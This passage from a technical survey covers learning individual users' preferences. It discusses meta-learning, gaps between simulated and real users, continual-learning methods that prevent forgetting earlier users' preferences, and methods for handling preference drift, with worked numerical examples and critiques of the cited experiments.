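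Learning across tasks leaves the learner with less to find out, and query selection helps it learn more from each answer. However, a two-way comparison can provide at most one bit of information, or 0.28 bits if 20% of answers are wrong. Query selection also depends on what the learner knows from earlier tasks. If a new user's reward function isn't among the candidates, no choice of question will find it. A question that the model rates as informative can also be impossible for a person to answer, as Hejna and Sadigh's users found.

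### Current language models with real people's histories

Large language models may be able to infer preferences from a prompt without being trained to do so. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on privacy in *CIDER*. They asked 169 people whether they would be comfortable with private information being shared in various situations. Each situation had nine versions of the message, from a vague one without names to a detailed one that identified the person. Twelve models then predicted a participant's answers in a new situation from up to six earlier ones.

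GPT-5.4 was the most accurate at 72.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.0%. Half of all answers were "yes", so always giving the same answer would score about 50%. Adding a participant's history improved a model's accuracy by up to 11.4 points. However, this is a fairly long history, since six situations contain 54 yes-or-no answers. GPT-5.4 gained 7.1 points when the history grew from one situation to six, but only 1.4 of those points came after the fourth situation.

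Smaller models used the same information much less effectively. Llama 3.1 8B never exceeded 59.7%, and Qwen3-8B did slightly worse with six situations than with four. *ComPASS* (2026), which tests emotional support for users with long interaction histories, found a similar divide. Every model above 100 billion parameters improved when given the history, while small general-purpose models got worse, but a small model trained on synthetic histories also improved.

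Average accuracy is an incomplete measure for privacy, because wrongly sharing a secret is usually worse than wrongly withholding a harmless detail. For most models, adding the history reduced one kind of error more than the other, or increased one. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 made fewer errors of both kinds for all nine versions. Guo and colleagues also tested each participant's history only against no history, not against another participant's history, so some of the gain may come from seeing how people in the study generally answered.

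Other results with real people are less encouraging. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four language models predicted whether researchers would be satisfied with personalised research reports. Even when given six examples and information about each researcher's papers and activity, the models did no better than always guessing the more common answer. Kirk and colleagues found that participants preferred both fine-tuned chatbots to the one given a written description of the user, even though that chatbot processed 38 times as many tokens. It made little difference whether the description contained only demographic facts or included a summary of the participant's past ratings and conversations.

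### Where simulated users go wrong

Most of the methods above learned from simulated users, so differences between simulated and real users matter. When Kirk and colleagues simulated their own participants, the simulated participants talked about different topics than the real ones, varied much less from one another, and were more influenced by where a reply appeared on the screen. Low variety is a particular problem for meta-learning, which can prepare a model only for the kinds of people in its training data.

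Simulated users differ from real ones across models and kinds of task. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing and found a large gap in behaviour. The simulators lacked some of the real users' habits and showed others that real users did not have. Combining pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour narrowed the gap. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) cites Hu and colleagues' comparison of 45 models, in which even strong models did not reliably simulate groups of people.

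*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real users of AI agents. The agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with real ones. The simulated users also gave uniformly positive feedback where real people expressed dissatisfaction. An encoder trained on such feedback would have few examples of answers from dissatisfied people.

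## Continual learning without losing earlier preferences

Meta-learning uses data from past customers to prepare a model to learn the next customer's preferences. A company that still serves those past customers also has to keep predicting their preferences well, with little access to their old data.

### Why a new task overwrites an old one

In the earlier toy example, a reward model had a single parameter θ. Ana's loss was ½θ² and Ben's was 0.1(θ − 1)². Fitting both together put θ at 0.17, with a total loss of 0.083. Suppose instead that Ana signs up first, and training on her answers takes θ to 0. When Ben signs up later, the company trains on his answers alone. Nothing in his data keeps θ near Ana's optimum, so θ moves to 1. Ben's loss is then zero, but Ana's has risen from 0 to 0.5, which is six times the total loss from joint training.

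The 0.083 comes from using one number for two different people. Continual learning methods try to avoid the other 0.417, which comes from training on the two people in sequence.

With more parameters, damage depends on the direction of the change. If the learner takes a gradient step of size α on the new task, the old task's loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\alpha\, g_{\text{old}}^{\top} g_{\text{new}} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, g_{\text{new}}^{\top} H_{\text{old}}\, g_{\text{new}},$$

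where g_old and g_new are the gradients of the two losses and H_old is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. The first term lowers the old loss if the gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they conflict. But a model that has just finished learning the old task is near that task's optimum, where g_old is close to zero. The second term then matters most, and it is positive for any direction to which the old loss is sensitive. A new task can therefore do harm without directly opposing the old one.

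### Measuring what the model lost

Let a_{k,j} be the accuracy on task j after training on task k. Suppose the company trains on Ana, Ben and Cleo in turn and tests the model after each stage:

| After training on | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | – | – |
| Ben | 76% | 80% | – |
| Cleo | 72% | 74% | 79% |

The average accuracy after the last stage is 75%. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *COPR*, also use two standard measures of what happened to the earlier tasks. Backward transfer compares each task's current accuracy with its accuracy just after the model learned it, and forgetting compares it with the best accuracy at any earlier stage:

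$$\text{BWT}_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\big(a_{k,j} - a_{j,j}\big), \qquad \text{FM}_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\max_{i<k}\big(a_{i,j} - a_{k,j}\big).$$

Ana's accuracy is 2 points above its starting value but 4 points below its peak. Ben's is 6 points below both its starting value and its peak. Average backward transfer is (2 − 6)/2 = −2 points, and average forgetting is (4 + 6)/2 = 5 points. Positive backward transfer means that later tasks improved predictions on earlier ones.

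Neither measure is much use without average accuracy. A model that never learned Ana's preferences would get an excellent forgetting score because it has nothing to forget.

### Three remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is replay, in which the company keeps some of Ana's answers and mixes them into the training data whenever it learns from somebody new. In a personal reward model, the stored answers take up little space, so the main drawback is the loss of privacy. Replay also risks overfitting, because the model is trained on the same few answers at every stage. Experiments on language models often replay 1% or 5% of the old data, which can mean hundreds of examples, but for someone who has answered 30 questions, 5% is one or two answers.

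A second remedy penalises change. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) lets unimportant parameters move and holds important ones near their old values:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_m F_m\,\big(\theta_m - \theta_m^{\text{old}}\big)^2.$$

F_m estimates how sensitive the old predictions are to parameter m. In the toy example, F is 1, and with λ = 1 the penalty is exactly Ana's loss. Training on Ben's answers then gives θ = 0.17, the joint optimum, even though the company has deleted Ana's data. With λ = 10 the model barely learns from Ben's answers (θ = 0.02), and with λ = 0.1 it mostly forgets Ana's (θ = 0.67).

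Real losses are not exactly quadratic, and a few comparisons give a poor estimate of F. For a linear Bradley–Terry model, one comparison adds p(1 − p)Δ_m² to F_m, where p is the predicted probability of the choice and Δ_m is how much the two options differ on feature m. If Ana only compared roads with equal tolls, F for the toll weight is zero. Training on later customers can then change that weight without penalty, which also changes the company's estimate of how much Ana cares about tolls. Penalties also accumulate as people join, so the shared weights gradually become harder to change. This makes it harder to update the model if the same people later change their minds, which the next section covers.

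The penalty can apply to the model's outputs instead of its parameters. This often requires a small replay memory too, to supply inputs for comparing old and new predictions.

The third remedy gives each task separate parameters, such as personal weights on a frozen shared basis. This prevents forgetting, but the basis can no longer improve, and the method requires identifying whose preferences are being predicted. Storage depends heavily on the design. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter language model through an adapter, a set of 84 million extra weights. Separate adapters for 1,000 people would need 84 billion weights, compared with 8,000 personal weights under a shared basis of eight dimensions.

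### Lifelong inverse reinforcement learning

Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton (2018), in *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine separate parameters with a shared part that keeps improving. They write the reward weights of task t as

$$\theta_t = L s_t,$$

where L is a library with k columns and s_t is a list of k coefficients, most of them zero. Each column of L is a reusable piece of a reward function, such as a dislike of dropping things. This is a shared basis with the extra assumption that each task needs only a few of its dimensions.

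When demonstrations of a new task arrive, the learner takes three steps. It first runs maximum entropy IRL on this task alone, which gives an estimate α_t of the reward weights and a matrix H_t that measures how firmly the demonstrations determine them. It then finds the library entries that best reproduce this estimate:

$$s_t = \arg\min_s \; (\alpha_t - Ls)^{\top} H_t\, (\alpha_t - Ls) + \mu \lVert s \rVert_1.$$

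The last term sums the absolute values of the coefficients, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. Finally, the learner updates L to reduce the average of this error over all tasks so far, with a penalty on large entries.

H_t determines when the library should override the single-task estimate. Suppose a commuter's trips firmly determine the weight on scenery (curvature 10) but barely constrain the weight on tolls (curvature 0.1). If a combination of library entries misses the single-task estimate by 1, it adds 10 to the error for scenery but only 0.1 for tolls. The learner therefore keeps the scenery estimate from the trips and relies mostly on the library for tolls.

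Once the learner has the summaries α_t and H_t, it no longer needs the demonstrations for task t, whereas Gleave and Habryka's method still needs them. The learner protects earlier tasks by using their summaries when it updates L.

With these summaries, the learner never has to repeat the slow IRL calculation for an old task, but they are not necessarily smaller than the data. In the first test below, H_t is a 217 × 217 matrix with about 47,000 entries, while the demonstrations of a task contain 512 steps in total.

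Mendez and colleagues tested the method on two simulated environments with 100 tasks each. In Objectworld, a 32 × 32 grid contains coloured objects, and each task assigns rewards for being near objects of two to four particular colours. In Highway, each simulated driver prefers the left or right lane and one of two speeds, with varying strength. The learner received 32 demonstrations per task in Objectworld and 256 in Highway.

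Once the library had been trained on enough tasks, the learned rewards were more accurate than those from single-task maximum entropy IRL, and agents trained on them performed better. The extra computation was small. In Objectworld, each task took about 17.1 seconds, compared with 16.6 seconds for the single-task method and 1,008 seconds for a stronger single-task method based on Gaussian processes.

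The experiment measures accuracy with a fixed number of demonstrations, so it doesn't show how many demonstrations the library saves, although saving them is the stated purpose. The reward functions are also built from a few reusable parts, which suits the method, and the demonstrators are again programs.

Mendez and colleagues compared the error on each task when the learner first encountered it with the error after all 100 tasks, averaged over 20 random task orders. Learning later tasks generally reduced the error on earlier ones, but some of the earliest tasks suffered negative transfer. This happened because the coefficients s_t stayed fixed while the library changed, so old coefficients could select entries whose meaning had changed.

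Refitting s_t to the current library whenever the agent returned to an old task reduced the negative transfer on the earliest tasks and increased the gains on other tasks. Refitting needs the stored α_t and H_t but no new demonstrations, and it added about a hundredth of a second per task. With refitting, the method also beat the Gaussian process method.

### Building a newcomer's behaviour from earlier strategies

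*Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022) introduces FLAIR, a method that reuses whole strategies instead of pieces of reward functions. It is for people who want the same thing done in different styles, such as table tennis players who return a ball with topspin or with a slice.

FLAIR keeps a collection of policies, one for each strategy it has learned. It first tries to imitate a new demonstration with a mixture of these policies. For example, if the topspin policy would set a motor command to 10 and the slice policy would set it to 5, a mixture with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 sets it to 8. FLAIR tries many random sets of weights and keeps the set that brings the mixture's behaviour closest to the demonstration. If the match is good enough, it stores only the weights. Otherwise it trains a new policy with adversarial IRL,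 and adds that policy to the collection if it matches the demonstration better than the mixture does.

FLAIR also learns a reward for each strategy and a task reward that all strategies share. An additional loss makes a strategy's reward respond to a demonstration in proportion to that strategy's weight in the mixture, which helps keep the strategies distinct.

On three simulated control tasks with ten demonstrations each, FLAIR created an average of 6.3, 5.3 and 3.3 strategies. Chen and colleagues report average returns 57% higher than those of the best competing methods. Because all the returns were negative, this means FLAIR's were 57% closer to zero. Finding a mixture took an average of 78% fewer practice episodes than training a policy to match the demonstration equally well. This reduces the robot's practice time but not the number of demonstrations the user must give. The true saving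 may be larger, because the average leaves out several competing policies that had not caught up after 10,000 episodes.

In a longer test with 100 demonstrations per task, FLAIR maintained its performance while using only 17, 10 and 6 strategies on the three tasks. These low counts are encouraging for storage, but Chen and colleagues had generated 95 of the demonstrations by mixing five basic policies, and real people's styles may not be mixtures of a few basic ones.

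They did test people on a real table tennis robot. One person taught it four strokes, and 28 others then demonstrated their preferred stroke five times each. These participants rated three versions of the robot without a fixed order:

| Robot's policy | Task score | Personal style score |
|---|---|---|
| Best mixture for this person | 66.9 | 96.6 |
| Policy trained from scratch | 56.6 | 90.0 |
| Worst mixture for this person | 59.5 | 70.3 |

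The worst mixture is a useful control because it uses the same four strokes with the wrong weights. It scored much lower on style, which is good evidence that the weights captured something about individual participants. Many of the chatbot experiments failed to establish this. A randomly chosen participant's weights would have been a fairer comparison than the worst ones.

The table tennis test doesn't measure forgetting, since the robot learned all four strokes before the participants arrived. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FLAIR could suffer catastrophic forgetting, because adversarial training keeps changing its rewards. Stored mixture weights preserve an earlier user's preferences only if the policies they combine stay the same.

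### Early methods for language models

Most continual learning experiments on language models treat each dataset as one task. Each dataset represents one goal, such as writing good summaries, and contains many people's judgements. The results are therefore evidence about how well one model can retain several goals, but they provide little evidence about whether it can keep several users' preferences separate.

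Zhang and colleagues' method, COPR, decides how far to move the model before it starts training. Let π_{t−1} be the model before task t. If the new preferences have reward r_t, the best policy that stays reasonably close to the old model gives response y to prompt x a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_t(x,y)/\beta},$$

where β sets how strongly the old model restrains the new one. The learner can't add this up over every possible response, so it uses only the responses that people have ranked. It also replaces r_t with evenly spaced scores based on the ranks. With two responses, the scores are 0.5 and −0.5.

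If β is 1 and the old model gives the two responses equal probability, the target probability for the preferred response, out of the two, is 73%. If the old model gave it 20%, the target is 40%. Training moves the model towards this target and stores the target for a small sample of old prompts. When the model later trains on another task, an extra loss penalises departures from the stored targets.

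A fixed target is meant to prevent overfitting during replay. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses each time it trains on a pair, whereas COPR's objective does not push beyond 73%, however often the same example is repeated.

The main test had three stages: answering questions helpfully and harmlessly, summarising Reddit posts, and completing film reviews positively. With 1% replay, the version described above had an average score of 0.863 and a backward transfer of 0.006, compared with 0.848 and −0.026 for DPO. A version that draws the rewards from a normal distribution scored 0.855 and had a backward transfer of −0.021, so retention depended on this seemingly minor choice.

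A companion paper, *COPR* (2024), replaces the fixed penalty with a constraint that the model stay at least as close to an old task's stored targets as it was when the new stage began. If the model moves further away, the weight on that task's penalty rises until it moves back. The table gives results on similar data, with 5% replay for methods that use replay. The average for full retraining comes from its three task scores.

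| Method | Average score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning in sequence | 0.720 | 0.043 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with EWC | 0.736 | 0.013 |
| DPO with replay | 0.758 | 0.024 |
| COPR | 0.774 | 0.029 |
| Retraining on all data with RLHF | 0.786 | – |

COPR had the best average among the methods that don't retrain on everything, and came close to full retraining. But it forgot more than DPO with replay and over twice as much as EWC. EWC forgot little partly because it had learned less.

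Tests that removed parts of the method suggest that replay produced most of the improvement. Without any constraint on old tasks, the average fell to 0.700. Ordinary replay of old examples raised it to 0.755, and the constraint added the remaining 0.019. Raising the replayed share from 1% to 10% improved the average from 0.764 to 0.784 and cut forgetting from 0.041 to 0.019. Since the first task has 35,200 training examples, even 1% is 352 examples, far more than most individual users will provide.

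Zhang and colleagues also tested training with fewer human labels. They divided a dataset of preferences on 18 subjects, including baking and physics, into three stages. After the first stage, the model ranked the second stage's responses in place of people. The final average was 0.902, against 0.897 with human labels throughout. When the model also labelled the first stage's data, which according to the results table left two of the three stages without human labels, the average was 0.887. Backward transfer was positive in every version. The subjects probably have much in common, and the automatic judge that scored the results had been trained on the same dataset, so it is unclear how far the saving in labels would extend to people who disagree.

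*CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, uses reinforcement learning, which COPR avoids. The model writes responses and a reward model scores them. The method then weights each response by whether it is more useful for learning the new preference or for retaining old behaviour. On summaries of Reddit posts, CPPO adapted to successive preferences better than several standard continual learning methods. As with COPR, the preferences were defined for groups of posts, not for individual readers.

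### One preference after another

Bhandari and colleagues tested sequential preference training without any protection against forgetting. They trained a Llama model with DPO on one objective and then on another, in both orders, using four datasets. Each stage started from the adapter that the previous stage had produced and used no replay.

Their accuracy measure counts a pair as correct if the trained model favours the preferred response by more than the original model did. If the original model favoured it by 2 on the log-probability scale and the trained model favours it by 1, the pair counts as wrong, even though the trained model still ranks the responses correctly. A score of 50% therefore means no overall change from the original model, and a fall to 57% doesn't mean the model now gets 43% of choices wrong.

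The table shows accuracy on the first objective in each sequence. The last column is from the opposite order and shows accuracy on that same objective after a model had trained only on the other one.

| Dataset | Order | After its own stage | After the second stage | After training only on the other objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% | 41.1% |
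| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% | 38.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% | 45.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% | 51.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% | 73.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% | 51.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Following instructions, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
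| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then following instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% | 84.3% |

Five of the eight sequences lost between 6 and 11 points on the first objective. None fell back to the level in the last column, which is roughly what complete forgetting would produce. On UltraFeedback, training on each objective improved results on the other.

A much stronger harmlessness signal, which dominated the final model in both orders, explains the PKU-SafeRLHF results better than training order does. Helpfulness lost 9.9 points when harmlessness came second, while harmlessness lost nothing in the reverse order. But helpfulness reached only 58.7% when it came second, so it ended at almost the same level either way. Harmlessness ended at 95.4% or 95.9%, depending on the order.

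Other measures also complicate the fall in helpfulness. The average margin by which the model favoured the more helpful response, relative to the original model, rose from 0.62 to 1.23 while accuracy fell. This can happen if some pairs improve a lot and a larger number get slightly worse. When Bhandari and colleagues measured the preference per word-piece, 51.3% of the pairs had improved between the two stages. Harmlessness training seems mostly to have strengthened the preference for helpful responses on some pairs and weakened it on others, rather than erasing it.

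The loss was broader on HH-RLHF, where only 39% of the helpfulness pairs improved after harmlessness training. The largest losses were on pairs where the model had been most confident. On UltraFeedback, the pairs where the model had been most confident gained the most, so confidence didn't consistently protect a preference or make it vulnerable.

### What decides between interference and transfer

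The last column of the table predicts the outcome well. In the three sequences where training only on the second objective had already raised the first far above 50%, the first objective held steady or improved. In the other five, it declined. Before adding a new preference, a company could run the same check by training a copy of the original model on the new preference alone and measuring the effect on the old one. This pattern comes from only four datasets, so it needs more testing before anyone treats it as a rule.

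Objectives can be compatible without being the same. In UltraFeedback, responses that follow instructions well also tend to be honest, so a model trained on either set of labels learns much of the other objective. Verbosity and coherence have less in common. Signal strength also matters. After the first stage, the harmlessness margin was 14.1 on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 0.9 on HH-RLHF.

Bhandari and colleagues found little sign of the obvious alternative explanation, that the objectives pull the parameters in opposite directions. In all eight sequences, the cosine between the new and old objectives' gradients was between −0.007 and 0.028, whereas directly opposed gradients would give −1. The team suggests gradual drift or a difference in signal strength instead. The second term in the earlier formula shows how forgetting could occur without opposed gradients, since steps at right angles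 to the old gradient still raise the old loss if it curves upward in that direction. The measurements cover only the adapter's parameters and a fixed batch of old examples, so they can't establish the mechanism.

The experiment also lacks a model trained on both objectives together. If joint training had reached 66% on both HH-RLHF objectives, that would mean the losses came from training in sequence. If it had reached only 58%, that would mean one model of this kind can't do both well and replay wouldn't help much. In HH-RLHF, fewer than 1% of prompts appear in both datasets, and none of the pairs Bhandari and colleagues checked had reversed labels. A single model could therefore satisfy both objectives in principle, so forgetting is a more plausible explanation for the HH-RLHF losses.

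### Keeping updates out of harm's way

Some methods alter the gradient itself. *HPSv3++* (2026) applies this idea to a reward model that scores computer-generated images. The original model had learned from comparisons of images by older generators, and needed to judge images from a newer one. At each step, the learner computes a gradient g_new on the new comparisons and a reference gradient g_ref on the old ones. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part:

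$$g_{\text{proj}} = g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}}^{\top} g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{ref}}.$$

With g_ref = (1, 1) and g_new = (−2, 1), the dot product is −1, so the two gradients conflict. The formula gives (−1.5, 1.5), which is at right angles to g_ref, so a small step along it leaves the old loss unchanged to a first approximation.

Accuracy on the old test set fell from 77.6% to 76.5%. On the new images, accuracy rose from 67.2% to 74.7% for judging visual quality and from 67.4% to 79.8% for judging how well an image matched its description. This is a good trade, and unlike the language model experiments, this one tested an actual reward model. However, the comparison doesn't include ordinary fine-tuning on the new data, so we can't tell how much forgetting the projection prevented.

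The method also draws its reference gradients from the old training set of 285,000 pairs. A learner with that much old data could train on both sets together, so *HPSv3++* provides little evidence about learning after a company has deleted its old data. Projection would also have changed little in Bhandari and colleagues' experiments, where the model forgot even though the gradients were already almost at right angles. The formula would have removed less than 1% of a typical update.

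Forgetting may depend more on the source of the training responses. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate responses from a fixed dataset, while on-policy reinforcement learning trains it on rewards for its own responses. Two 2025 papers, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal) and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues), found that on-policy reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at similar performance on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues link forgetting to how far the model's behaviour on the new task moves from its original behaviour. A model that learns from its own responses tends to find a solution near its starting point, while training on a fixed dataset can move it much further away.

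These papers measure whether a model keeps capabilities such as general knowledge and reasoning, not whether it still predicts or satisfies an earlier preference. This matters because a new preference can change which response is right, whereas a new skill doesn't change the answer to an old arithmetic problem. Bhandari and colleagues used DPO with fixed pairs of responses, so repeating their eight sequences with on-policy training would directly test whether the advantage of on-policy training carries over to preferences.

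## Learning when a person's preferences change

The methods in the previous section protect Ana's old answers. That is right when Ben signs up, because his arrival doesn't change what Ana wants. But if Ana comes to prefer the motorway, a company using these methods will keep recommending the wrong road. A change in one person's preferences over time is called preference drift.

### A new person or a changed one

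Ana's change of mind replaces her reward function, whereas Ben's arrival adds a new one without changing hers. Her old answers therefore no longer describe anyone's preferences. Suppose she chose the coast road 20 times before changing her mind and has chosen the motorway every time since. A model that counts all her answers equally will favour the coast road until she has chosen the motorway 21 times. A penalty on changing her reward weights would delay the correction further.

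Drift also makes the usual measures unreliable. If the model predicted 80% of Ana's old answers and now predicts 30% of them, the forgetting measure records a loss of 50 points, even if the model has correctly learned her new preferences. A fair test needs new answers from Ana. Labelling the data by person doesn't help either, because the company already knows that the answers are hers and has to work out whether they still describe the same task.

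### Four hard cases

Some surprising answers are mistakes. Suppose Ana prefers the coast road to the motorway by 2 points, so she takes it 88% of the time, and the company thinks there is a 2% chance that her preference has just reversed. By Bayes' rule, one motorway trip raises that chance to 13%, two in a row raise it to 53%, and three raise it to 89%. A system that concluded after one motorway trip that her preference had reversed would usually be wrong, but one that waited for three would make several bad recommendations after a real change.

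A temporary mood can produce the same three trips. If Ana is only in a hurry this week, the company should recommend the motorway now but keep its old estimate for next week. *RAIE* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film viewer whose taste moves from mystery to horror and stays there, with a brief rise in comedy at the end. Nobody could tell from the first few comedies whether that change would last too.

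A learner that leaves out part of the context can mistake a stable preference for a changed one. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes a user called Kate who usually wants Coke but prefers tea when she is sleepy. If she rejects a Coke when sleepy, the learner should add that condition to its model and keep the Coke preference for other times. If she later wants coffee instead of tea when sleepy, her preference has changed, but only for that condition.

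Finally, a person's preferences may change in only one respect. For example, someone who liked short, formal replies may start to want long, formal ones. Uniform forgetting discounts everything the learner knows about this person, so the learner has to relearn the preference for formality. Selective forgetting tries to discount only what is out of date.

### How PEARL restores uncertainty

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a method of selective forgetting for a system that chooses which chatbot's reply to show. For each prompt, the system shows one of four candidate replies and learns the user's rating of only that reply, which makes this a contextual bandit problem. Greedy selection always shows the reply with the highest predicted rating, so it can be slow to discover what the user likes after their taste changes. Exploration sometimes shows a reply whose rating is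 less certain, but the user then sees a worse reply whenever the one with the highest predicted rating was in fact the best.

A small neural network turns the user's features and a reply k into a list of 128 numbers, g_k, and predicts a rating μ_k from them. The system also keeps a matrix A that records which directions in this 128-dimensional space it has data on:

$$A = \lambda I + \sum_t g_t g_t^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_k = \sqrt{g_k^{\top} A^{-1} g_k}.$$

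Here λ sets the uncertainty before any data arrive, and σ_k is the uncertainty about reply k. It is small if the system has already shown many replies that point in the same direction. In a standard neural bandit, each new rating can only reduce this uncertainty, even if the rating contradicts the prediction. PEARL adds a way for it to grow back:

1. Show the reply with the highest μ_k + γε_uσ_k, where ε_u is a running average of the size of the prediction errors for user u, and γ is 4.
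2. Observe the rating r and add the reply to A, which lowers the uncertainty in its direction.
3. If the error |r − μ_k| is larger than ε_u, and ε_u is above 0.05, add uncertainty back in that direction:

$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\,(r-\mu_k)^2\, g_k g_k^{\top}.$$

4. Replace ε_u with 0.3ε_u + 0.7|r − μ_k|.
5. Periodically retrain the network on recent ratings and rebuild A.

The default for η is 0.01, and a cap keeps the uncertainty in any direction from exceeding its level before any data was collected. Step 3 changes only the system's confidence, and its predictions stay the same until the network retrains. The extra uncertainty is meant to make the system collect the ratings it needs to improve them.

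Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy illustrate this with a user whose taste in length flips while their taste in formality stays the same. Suppose length and formality are separate directions, A⁻¹ is 0.0100 in each, and ε_u is 0.1, so the uncertainty σ is 0.10 in both. The system shows the user a short reply with a predicted rating of 0.9, but the user rates it 0.2.

Step 2 lowers the length entry of A⁻¹ from 0.0100 to 0.0099. The error of 0.7 is well above 0.1, so step 3 adds 0.01 × 0.7² = 0.0049 and brings the entry to 0.0148. The uncertainty about length is now 0.12, and the uncertainty about formality is still 0.10. Step 4 raises ε_u to 0.52.

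The exploration bonus γε_uσ was 0.04 in both directions before the surprise. It is now 0.25 for length and 0.21 for formality. Most of the increase comes from the running error, which encourages exploration in every direction for this user. Only the difference between 0.25 and 0.21 favors exploring length over formality, and it grows with further surprises about length.

Uniform forgetting would have scaled up the whole matrix, so raising the length entry from 0.0099 to 0.0148 would also have raised the formality entry by half. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy estimate that if about five of 128 directions change, restoring uncertainty selectively is roughly 25 times as efficient. This figure is 128 divided by 5, which assumes that the system starts out about equally certain in every direction. It compares the total uncertainty added, so the user won't necessarily need to give 25 times fewer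 ratings.

The example is also unusually easy to interpret because the reply stood out only for its length. If a reply is both short and formal, PEARL can't tell from a bad rating which quality the user disliked, and step 3 restores uncertainty along the combination of the two. PEARL can separate the two tastes only if some replies differ mainly in length.

### The simulated drift on PRISM

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on the PRISM ratings, with drift they introduced themselves. They trained the network on half of each user's data, then picked a fraction of the users and inverted all of their ratings, so that a 0.9 on the 0-to-1 scale became 0.1. They kept only the 18.5% of interactions that had four replies with clearly different ratings. The table shows the average rating of the chosen replies after ten passes through the data, averaged over 20 random seeds.

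| Users inverted | PEARL | PEARL without step 3 | Greedy | Network never updated | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | – | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

The main result is for 50%, where PEARL beat greedy selection by 4.0 points on a 100-point scale. (A separate table gives greedy selection 0.613 in what looks like the same test, which would reduce the lead to 2.8.) PEARL also beat the best other neural bandit by 2.5 points. That bandit is PEARL without step 3, so the 2.5 points are the gain from restoring uncertainty. Updating the network at all mattered more, since greedy selection beat the fixed network by 6.0 points.

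PEARL also beat methods that forget uniformly by about 3 to 10 points. A sliding window, which uses only the latest 200 to 1,000 interactions, scored between 0.544 and 0.560, barely better than random choice. All users shared one window, so even the largest held fewer than one rating per user on average. Gradually discounting old evidence scored 0.614 or 0.581, depending on the rate. The 3-to-10-point range excludes a simpler method, which resets all confidence whenever the average error across users gets too high. This method scored 0.621, 2.0 points behind PEARL.

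Greedy selection did as well as PEARL or better in several conditions. With stable preferences, it was ahead by 0.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant. After one pass through the data, it led by 1.3 points when 25% of users had their preferences inverted, the two were statistically tied at 50%, and PEARL led by 4.7 points at 75%. The single pass is arguably the more realistic test, because real users don't keep asking the same few questions. Users in the experiment had only about 3.3 interactions each, so later passes repeated the same prompts and replies, and the system could partly learn the ratings of those particular replies.

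In another test, the ratings of 75% of users moved gradually towards their inverted values over the first three passes and then stayed there. Greedy selection was ahead after the first and third passes, but PEARL finished 3.6 points ahead. Without selective forgetting (step 3), PEARL would have finished only 0.2 points lower, so almost all of its benefit in this test came from exploring more when predictions were poor.

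None of these tests covers a user whose preference changes only for length. Inverting a user's ratings reverses all of that user's preferences, so every user who changed at all changed completely. The accompanying simulation with ten artificial users also reversed every preference. The case for selective forgetting when one preference changes and the others don't therefore rests on the argument about directions. An experiment could test it by changing only how length affects the ratings.

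Inverting the preferences of half the users is also a far more drastic change than any we know of among PRISM's participants. Nearly all of them told Kirk and colleagues two years later that they stood by their stated preferences.

### A memory that the system can edit

Liang and colleagues store preferences as short written notes instead of in model weights. They distinguish errors an agent makes because it lacks information about what the user wants, for example when the user is new, from errors it makes because it relies confidently on a note that is out of date. Asking the user before acting can prevent the first kind of error. It doesn't reliably prevent the second, because an agent that is confident in an outdated note has no reason to ask.

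Their method, Personalized Agents from Human Feedback (PAHF), therefore uses feedback from both before and after the agent acts. The agent first searches its notes about the user and asks a question if they don't settle the request. Once it has acted, the user can correct it. A language model decides whether an answer or correction contains personal information, summarises it as a note, and looks for a similar note in memory. If it finds one, it rewrites that note to include the new information. Otherwise it adds a new note.

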